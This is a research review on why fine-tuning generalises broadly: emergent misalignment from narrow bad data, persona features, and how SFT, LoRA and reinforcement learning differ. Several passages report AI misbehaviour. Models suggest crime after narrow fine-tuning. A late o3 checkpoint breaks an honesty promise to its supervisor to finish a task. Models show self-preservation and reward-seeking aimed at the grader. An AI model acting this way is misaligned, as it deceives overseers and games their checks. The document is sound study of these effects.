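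Training on data other than code can produce the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned for every subject, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. A model trained on bad advice about cars put robbing a bank first when asked for ten ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

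Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers. Health advice caused misalignment only when at least a quarter of the data was incorrect, and code only when at least three quarters was. The effect was easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

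### A character learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the characters, or personas, that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Pretraining text includes the words of careful experts, criminals and cynics. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes a malicious character more active, because imitating a character who would give such advice lowers the training loss. The model then imitates that character on other topics too, such as marriage and money.

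The Bayesian calculation from the section on number rules shows why this would favour the broad rule. Suppose a model allows for three possible authors of its answers. In this invented example, a careful assistant writes insecure code 5% of the time, and the other two each do so 90% of the time.

| Author | Before | After three insecure answers | After three answers for a security course |
|---|---|---|---|
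| Careful assistant | 98.9% | 1.5% | 98.9% |
| Malicious in general | 1.0% | 89.5% | 1.0% |
| Bad only at code | 0.1% | 9.0% | 0.1% |

The malicious author stays ten times as probable as the bad coder, as in the prior, because both would write the same code. In the last column, a careful assistant would also supply insecure code 90% of the time, so the examples change nothing. Real models give harmful answers much less often than the third column suggests, so if they infer a character, that character only partly determines what they write.

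To look for such characters, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down each of a model's internal vectors into a few active features, here from a set of 2.1 million. They took the 1,000 features whose activations had increased most in the misaligned models and added each in turn to the vectors of the original GPT-4o. The feature that caused the most misalignment is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Subtracting it from the misaligned models' vectors made them less misaligned. Several of the other features that caused misalignment were related to sarcasm.

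Wang and colleagues selected these features for their effect on misalignment, so that effect is not independent evidence. The text that activates them is stronger evidence, because the method did not require it to involve characters. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature with the opposite effect. It is linked to the ordinary assistant, and its activation fell more than any other feature's in the misaligned models. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1%. The models may therefore have lost a good character as much as they gained a bad one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also blurs the differences between the characters a model can play.

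Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers after two different system prompts (standing instructions), one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences between the resulting vectors defined a small set of directions. Removing these directions from the model's vectors throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the original directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned on harmful advice raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

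However, the model without these directions did not learn the narrow behaviour either. Its score for giving bad advice on the training subject fell from 0.90 to zero, so we can't tell whether Nadaf removed the link between narrow and broad behaviour or the ability to give bad advice. He also extracted the directions from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, so they may not have come from pretraining.

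Wen and colleagues took versions of OLMo 3 saved at many points in one pretraining run and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some versions became more misaligned and others slightly safer, although they had the same architecture and their pretraining text came from the same randomly shuffled collection. Whether fine-tuning makes a model more or less safe can therefore depend on its weights when fine-tuning begins. Wen and colleagues suspect that the internal link between insecure code and bad characters breaks and recovers during pretraining, but they did not test this.

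Pretraining text may also be a poor substitute for fine-tuning data, even when it contains the right characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on human-written documents related to these features did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. This may be because the answers show how the assistant behaves towards a user, rather than how some author writes.

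### Loss of safety training

Fine-tuning might also change behaviour broadly simply by eroding a model's safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours this explanation, and there is evidence that such erosion occurs. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) taught models 24 traits, such as cooperation and power-seeking, one at a time, and measured how the other traits changed. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average change across all these fine-tuning runs was towards the base model, and it had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the chat model made from it.

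This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because harmless data would then have much the same effect as harmful data. In one of Nadaf's comparisons, fine-tuning on harmful data from four subjects led to 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with 1.0% for the same amount of harmless data. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on incorrect advice made a version of GPT-4o with no safety training about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

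The misaligned models also do not simply return to their pretrained behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to score how harmless Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answers were at each stage, with 100 as the safest score.

| Question | Pretrained model | Chat model | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | 86.6 | 97.1 | 79.8 |
| Having had enough of a husband | 67.9 | 99.1 | 93.7 |

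The fine-tuned model was less safe than the pretrained one on money but much safer on marriage. Across questions, the scores of the pretrained and misaligned models correlated at only about 0.3 on average.

Earlier training affects how broadly fine-tuning on narrow data damages a model's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that a model previously rewarded for beneficial traits lost less of its alignment when fine-tuned on bad medical advice, especially outside medicine.

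### A general solution that is easier to reach

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) explain the broad change without appealing to characters. As Zhang and colleagues summarise their work, training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights lowers the loss a lot, and stable if small disturbances to the weights do little harm.

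To give bad advice only about medicine, a network has to change its advice and make the change depend on the subject. If all the training examples are about medicine, the loss does not reward this extra condition. A network that gives bad advice on everything fits the data just as well and may need a simpler change. In the theories described earlier, Anguita and colleagues and Ma and colleagues likewise found that gradient training favours some perfect solutions over others without anyone specifying which. This account is compatible with the character account, because a character that already exists in the weights could make the general solution easy to learn.

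Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by changing the learning rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, with learning rates that declined smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. They then recorded the largest difference in alignment between any two runs where the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned.

This difference was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but only 1.5 to 4.1 points on sets of 200 and 320 questions, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. Runs that learned the financial advice better were generally worse aligned elsewhere. None of the schedules led to a clearly better-aligned model at a similar loss. This is what we would expect if the general solution is much easier to reach than a narrow one. But the study tried the schedules on only one model and one dataset. Schedules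 also only change the path through the same set of possible solutions, so a narrow solution could exist that none of these paths reached.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, did find a way to reduce the spread. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical or sports advice and compared the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject, p_in, with the rate on another subject, p_out. The two rates were related by

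Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly unsafe behaviour on the other subject rises with unsafe behaviour on the training subject. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, for example, a rate of 90% on the training subject corresponds to 61% on the other. If β is 0.4 instead, it corresponds to about 50%.

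For each pair of subjects, all five models fell close to the same line. One of them, Falcon Mamba, is not a transformer, so the spread is not unique to transformers. Changes to the learning rate, the length of training and the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along its line without changing the slope. These changes reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn the unsafe advice less well.

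Training only three layers had a different effect. For medical advice and do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Models trained in the last layers could learn the medical behaviour well and still give fewer unsafe answers elsewhere. So a narrower solution exists, and which layers a developer trains affects whether training finds it. This evidence only concerns spread from one kind of advice to another, because Mukherjee and colleagues, unlike Betley and colleagues, did not ask the models about ruling the world.

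Restricting training to certain layers did not help with every behaviour. Excessive flattery appeared on other subjects almost as often as in training, whichever layers were trained.

### Similarity to the training data

Both accounts predict a broad change, but neither predicts which questions it will affect most. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that harmful answers are more common on questions that resemble the training data. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's vector for each prompt was from the average vector of the training prompts.

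After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning, it averaged −0.07, so the pattern is not merely due to some prompts being easier to answer harmfully. The −0.73 figure overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of any single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer that gave the best result.

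Zhang and colleagues made a similar prediction for individual questions. A model's vectors from before the narrow fine-tuning explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards. This worked about as well with the pretrained model as with the chat model. But the vectors also encode what a question is about, and some subjects lead to harmful answers more often than others, so part of the prediction may reflect the questions rather than any bias in the model.

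The format of the data matters as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote training sets in another format, for example turning medical advice into short computer programs, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. They then extracted the direction in which fine-tuning had moved each model's vectors. In OLMo, bad medical advice and bad financial advice gave similar directions (cosine similarity 0.77), but bad medical advice and insecure code gave almost unrelated directions (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

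If every dataset activated the same general evil character, these directions should have been much more alike. Li and colleagues conclude that the character account is at best incomplete. A version with several characters could still fit, since Wang and colleagues found that different training sets activated different mixtures of features, but allowing more characters makes the account less predictive.

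Fine-tuning on data without any bad behaviour can also cause misalignment. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, but the same behaviour was inappropriate in the test setting. Fine-tuning raised misalignment on questions about gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. A malicious character is unlikely to explain this result. The models seem to have learned a behaviour without learning where it applies, which is closer to the general-solution account.

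### The same kind of data in a prompt

Afonin and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, reported in 2025 that narrow examples in a prompt can also make a model broadly misaligned. If so, the effect can occur without mechanisms that depend on weight changes, such as the loss of safety training.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods directly, but used different examples for each. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code, and put eight openly evil answers to general questions into the prompts of the original models. Across 2,000 user prompts, the fine-tuned models' answers averaged 27.7 for evilness on a scale from 0 to 100, and the prompted models' answers averaged 17.5. An instruction to be evil produced an average of 49.9.

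Only fine-tuning caused more harm on prompts closer to the training data. With examples in the prompt, harm tended to increase with distance, with an average correlation of 0.43. This suggests that the two methods spread bad behaviour differently, but the difference may come from the choice of examples. A model has to generalise from a narrow subject like insecure code, whereas evil answers to general questions already show the broad behaviour.

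Hunter and colleagues came closer to a like-for-like comparison. For each of 24 traits, they either fine-tuned a model on 50 examples or put eight examples from the same set into its prompt. They compared how much each method changed the traits it was not meant to change. The correlation between the two methods' side effects was 0.67 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B but only 0.16 in the chat version.

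The two versions have the same architecture, so post-training must be responsible for the difference. Fine-tuning tended to move the chat model back towards its base version, as described above, and examples in a prompt may not do this. The base model has no post-training to undo, which could explain why the two methods had more similar side effects in that model. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they used more examples for fine-tuning, so the results may also differ partly because one method was stronger than the other.

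A model can also infer a character from a prompt in which every statement is harmless. Wen and colleagues gave OLMo 3 about a hundred facts from the life of a historical figure, written as answers in the first person. The facts for one figure included a dog named Blondi and the alias "Wolf", from which the model had to infer that the speaker was Adolf Hitler. From 2 trillion tokens of pretraining onwards, the 32-billion-parameter model gave the right name about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on further questions, such as the name of the speaker's doctor, varied between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next. Recognising a character and answering consistently as that character are therefore separate abilities, and only the first was stable. The test measured knowledge of a biography, so it does not show that the model would adopt the person's values.

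### Bird names, sports teams and neutral data

The broad change isn't always harmful. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to give 19th-century bird names generally acted as if it were living in that century. This fits the idea that a model infers a setting or a character from narrow evidence, because there are few other reasons to use outdated names.

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tried to predict such an inference. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 99 examples in which it named a favourite team from the American South, and another on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. He expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. He then asked each model to rate its agreement with nine political positions from 0 to 9.

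Both models' answers changed a good deal, but in similar ways and without a clear political direction. Both sets of answers supported gun rights more strongly than the original model's, and both supported abortion. The original model put at least 95% of its probability on one number for eight of the nine questions, while the fine-tuned models spread theirs over several. When Terry asked the fine-tuned models to explain their more extreme answers, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense.

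Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually declined to do, or may have become less coherent. The team someone supports is also much weaker evidence of their politics than an outdated bird name is of the century a text comes from. Terry did not include a control model trained on preferences unrelated to any region, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

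Hunter and colleagues did include such a control. They fine-tuned models on data designed to teach no particular trait, and in Qwen3.5-9B this still shifted untargeted traits about half as much as teaching a specific trait typically did. Some deliberate training in harmless traits had worse side effects. Models taught to cooperate complied more often with harmful requests, and models taught to claim that they were sentient showed a stronger drive for self-preservation. Both effects appeared in all three models tested. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of such side effects, based on descriptions of the traits, had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the results. The side effects of the same fine-tuning on other models predicted the results much better, with a correlation of 0.71.

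## Supervised fine-tuning, LoRA and reinforcement learning compared

Most of the models in the previous section were trained with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model can also learn the same task through reinforcement learning. If the two methods lead the same pretrained model to behave differently on new inputs, the way training updates the weights may have its own inductive bias.

### Imitating answers and reweighting them

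In supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from a fixed source, such as human experts or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model in training produces them itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses as

supervised fine-tuning: L = −E[log π(y | x)], with y from the fixed source

reinforcement learning: L = −E[A(x, y) · log π(y | x)], with y from the model

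Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The advantage A compares the answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

The supervised loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the source of the training data does, whatever the model preferred before. Reinforcement learning has no such target and can only make answers that the model already produces more or less likely.

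Suppose a prompt asks for an even digit, and the starting model answers "2" with probability 0.6, "8" with 0.1 and "7" with 0.3. The table shows four ways of being right every time. The last column gives the distance from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence of the trained model's probabilities q from the starting model's probabilities p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p(y)]

| Trained model | "2" | "8" | "7" | KL |
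|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops "7" and rescales the rest | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Imitates a source that always answers "2" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Imitates a source that gives each even answer half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Imitates a source that always answers "8" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

The first row has the smallest possible distance. For any q that is always correct, the KL divergence equals −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, plus the divergence of q from the first row, which is never negative. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this for any finite set of answers that are either right or wrong. They also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the nearest correct solution. The second proof treats training as repeated rounds of keeping the correct answers and refitting the model to them.

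Ordinary gradient steps come close to this solution but don't reach it. If each answer has its own adjustable score, following the gradient until "7" has a probability of 0.01 leaves "2" at 0.96 and "8" at 0.03. Training reinforces "2" more because the model produces it more often. The distance is then 0.38, compared with a minimum of 0.31 at that error rate. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) cites earlier analyses that also found that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's outputs.

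If the starting model almost never answered "8", reinforcement learning would have almost no chance to reward that answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning could teach it directly. This limit on reinforcement learning is in practice close to the exclusive bias described in the first section.

### New rules in a card game and in navigation

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules change between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards into an equation equal to 24. Under the rules in the prompt, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left".

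The training data fitted both the rule "use the card values in the prompt" and the rule "count every face card as 10", but only the first works in the test. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on each task, then trained the resulting model further with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. The table gives success rates for cards and single-step accuracy for navigation, both as percentages under the new rules.

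| Task | Shared start | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them all, in one case from 80.8% to 1.3%. Choosing directions at random would score higher than 1.3%, so the fine-tuned model probably kept giving compass directions. Reinforcement learning helped only slightly in the card game, where the model still failed on 85% of the text problems.

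The same pattern appeared when the images changed but the rules did not. After training on black cards, success on red ones fell from 23.6% to 13.7% with supervised fine-tuning and rose to 41.2% with reinforcement learning. On routes in unfamiliar cities, success fell from 16.7% to 11.1% with supervised fine-tuning and rose to 77.8% with reinforcement learning.

The example with even digits suggests a reason for the contrast. Both methods started from a model that could already sometimes follow a new rule in the prompt, and the model could earn reward in reinforcement learning without any change to that ability. Supervised fine-tuning pushed the model towards particular solutions in which a king always counted as 10.

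However, reinforcement learning also gave the model feedback from a program that checked each answer, and the model could then revise its answer. The score on text cards with new values rose by only 0.48 percentage points with one checking step, but by 5.99 points with ten steps and the same total computation. Much of the gain therefore depended on practice in correcting mistakes, which is a different skill from giving a good first answer.

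### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues studied which existing abilities a model loses when it learns a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on success, with no added penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including tests of coding and common-sense reasoning.

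One study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new skill and retaining performance on old tasks. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell considerably with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues used an image network small enough to train to completion. They first trained it to classify both handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, and likewise for odd digits, so the network could score perfectly with many different sets of probabilities. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

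The KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the digit images, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for both methods together. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. A developer can measure KL divergence on the new task without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

KL(p ‖ q), the version averaged over the starting model's answers, predicted forgetting best. The proof concerns KL(q ‖ p), so it does not directly explain the best predictor. This difference matters little in the digit experiment, where KL(q ‖ p) explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

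The correlation could still have another cause, so Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the training answers. For the digits, they calculated the set of correct labels closest to the starting network's predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. So a model can keep its old abilities without a reward, as long as the training answers stay close to what it would already output.

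Song Lai and colleagues had offered another explanation in 2025, attributing the reduced forgetting to the use of wrong answers as negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| A fixed source | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

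The two methods in the top row behaved alike and forgot less, while SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning. At least on this task, then, the source of the answers mattered more than whether training used negative examples.

Whether this is an inductive bias depends on what counts as training data. If the data are the prompts and the reward, the sampling is part of the learner, and its tendency toward nearby solutions is an inductive bias. If the data include every answer the model trains on, the difference between the two methods comes from their data. The first definition is more useful to developers because they supply the prompts and the reward, while the model produces the answers.

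### Other explanations for the gap

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on data, in models that process both images and text. It attributes reinforcement learning's better generalization to the training examples and proposes filtering those used for supervised fine-tuning. It also cites evidence that small models can reason better after supervised fine-tuning on another model's outputs than after reinforcement learning. If which method works better depends on the examples, the update rule alone cannot explain the difference.

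Training settings could also explain part of the gap. On the image version of the card game, supervised fine-tuning did not match reinforcement learning even under the original rule, although Chu and colleagues tried ten more combinations of learning rates and trainable parts. The scores under the new rule therefore come from models that had learned the task to different degrees. Chu and colleagues also compared the methods at equal computation, so stopping supervised fine-tuning earlier might have preserved more of the ability to follow new rules. Shenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem for forgetting by comparing trade-offs. In Akata and colleagues' study of functions, described earlier, better accuracy could also explain the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning.

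The result of reinforcement learning also depends on the supervised fine-tuning before it. When Chu and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning in the card game, every run failed because the original model gave long, disorganised responses and they could not extract an answer. After too much supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's ability to use new card values. DeepSeek had successfully trained a different base model without supervised fine-tuning first, so the amount needed varies between models.

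GRPO, the method in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, shows why the starting point matters. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With eight independent answers, each correct with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

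At p = 0.2 this is 83%, but at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99 it is only 8%. A model that is nearly always wrong, or that always gives the same answer, therefore provides few comparisons to learn from.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* reports that supervised fine-tuning on more varied worked solutions improves generalisation after reinforcement learning. More frequent mixed rewards might explain this, but the supporting measurement covers only one model and 64 mathematics prompts. The paper proposes a causal test in which both conditions have the same number of prompts with mixed rewards.

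### How LoRA restricts the update

LoRA changes which weight updates are possible, and a developer can combine it with either kind of training. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. In the usual set-up B starts at zero, so the first plain gradient step changes only B. If G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use, the changes to W on that step are

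full fine-tuning: −η G

LoRA: −η G AᵀA

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes LoRA's update as compressing the gradient through Aᵀ and decompressing it through A. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16, the first step can use only the part of the gradient that lies along 16 of the 4,096 input directions. Later steps also adjust A, but the total change never has a rank above 16, so LoRA cannot reach some solutions that full fine-tuning could.

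According to the same survey, instruction tuning with LoRA keeps a model closer to its pretrained knowledge, while full fine-tuning fits the new examples more closely. LoRA also changes token probabilities less and reduces forgetting, but it is more sensitive to hyperparameters than full fine-tuning, particularly the learning rate.

Restricting the rank of weight changes may do little harm in reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) analysed the weight changes in eight language models trained with seven algorithms. The strongest rank-1 part of the change alone recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank changes in their own models, but the two results are compatible because a single direction can account for nearly all of the useful effect of a full-rank change.

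They also examined an earlier report that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights. In their models, this sparsity came from a low-precision number format that rounded very small changes to zero. With a more precise format, the changes were no longer sparse and performance was the same.

*The Path Not Taken* nevertheless argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning affect different parts of a weight matrix. Supervised fine-tuning mainly changes the matrix's principal directions, which contribute most to its output, while reinforcement learning hardly rotates them. Some LoRA variants designed for supervised fine-tuning, such as PiSSA, therefore work poorly with reinforcement learning.

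*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) is older but measured forgetting in more detail. It trained models on code or mathematics, using either large amounts of text, as in pretraining, or instructions paired with answers. The table gives their scores on earlier abilities after training, where a higher score means less forgetting.

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA (rank) |
|---|---|---|
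| Code, text | 0.545 | 0.617 (256) |
| Code, instructions | 0.414 | 0.509 (64) |
| Mathematics, text | 0.613 | 0.616 (256) |
| Mathematics, instructions | 0.559 | 0.567 (256) |

LoRA's advantage was clear for code and almost absent for mathematics at this high rank. LoRA also learned less, so part of the difference may come from changing the model less overall. To show that LoRA retains more for the same gain, an experiment has to compare models that perform equally well on the new task.

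*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that the two methods can perform equally well while changing the weights in different ways. Any weight matrix is a sum of directions, each with a strength called a singular value. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions were very different from any in the pretrained matrix. The paper calls these intruder dimensions, and full fine-tuning did not produce them.

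A simplified example shows how low rank could have this effect. Suppose the strongest directions in a pretrained matrix have strengths of 10 and 5, and all the others are below 1. A rank-1 change of strength 8 along an unused direction would make that direction the second strongest in the matrix. Full fine-tuning could spread a change of the same overall size evenly over 100 directions, with a strength of only 0.8 in each.

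The paper reports that intruder dimensions cause forgetting, which seems to conflict with LoRA's reputation for reducing it. At least part of the conflict arises because forgetting depends on the training settings. LoRA models trained with different learning rates and scaling factors for BA reached nearly the same accuracy on the new task but generalised very differently, and some forgot more than fully fine-tuned models. LoRA therefore can't be relied on to keep forgetting low in every setting. New directions in the weights also don't always lead to very different representations, since on the number pairs LoRA's representations stayed close to those of full fine-tuning.

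### Whose preferences a model follows

Reinforcement learning depends on a grader, an automated process that scores the model's answers. A model that scores well throughout training may be trying to do what its developers want, or what it expects the grader to reward. Both strategies produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second strategy reward-seeking and describe a test they designed to distinguish it from the first.

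A model can seek reward without reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the developers did not intend. In an example from *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a model considers cheating on a programming test but refrains because a grader would probably notice. The model does what the developers wanted, but it does so to get the reward.

Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about its grader by fine-tuning it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens with rank-32 LoRA. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so that neither copy could simply imitate such behaviour.

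They had first tried documents about a single authority, but models inferred the other authorities' preferences from it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Giving the grader and another authority opposite preferences prevents this. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the style, the measure is

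gap = logit R(grader prefers it) − logit R(other authority prefers it)

where logit R = ln[R/(1 − R)]. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right authority for each.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor to be honest. In the documents, one of the grader and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty and the other preferred finishing the task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise, with gaps calculated from the percentages.

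| Stage of the run | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had also broken the promise about 87% of the time before it received any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty therefore caused the large change, making the model mostly honest. This honesty appears to have depended on what the model expected the grader to reward.

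Later versions also tended to choose the option the grader preferred more often across fourteen coding evaluations with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Results changed much less or not at all when the comparison was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so it is unlikely that the later versions had merely become more responsive to documents in general.

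All the versions come from one reinforcement learning run, so architecture and pretraining cannot explain the change. But the study has no matching run of supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks, so the tasks or the grader could have caused the change as easily as the update rule.

vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ, so this doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that any reinforcement learning makes a model more reward-seeking.

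A model can also become more likely to follow the grader while staying close to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured distance from the starting model on the new task's prompts. Two models can give nearly the same answers on those prompts and still behave differently when the grader and the developers disagree.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework quantifies the training pressures behind these changes. Van der Weij and colleagues report that experiments with several training pipelines and models support it.

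*Physics of RL* predicts that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because working out what the grader scores highly can raise the reward in many environments, whereas other habits may help in only one.

To see why this might happen, suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. In a single environment, all of them could reinforce a habit that works only there. With 100 equally common environments, only about 10 updates could reinforce each local habit, while all 1,000 could still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. The model must already use the general strategy sometimes, though, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that the model produces.

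The prediction comes from a toy model, and its application to language models is a hypothesis. In the model, reward-seeking eventually dominates if training is varied enough, even when it starts out very improbable. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

The o3 measurements are consistent with this hypothesis but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run and did not vary the mixture of tasks. A direct test requires training copies of the same model with equal compute, some on few kinds of task and others on many, and measuring how strongly each copy follows its grader.
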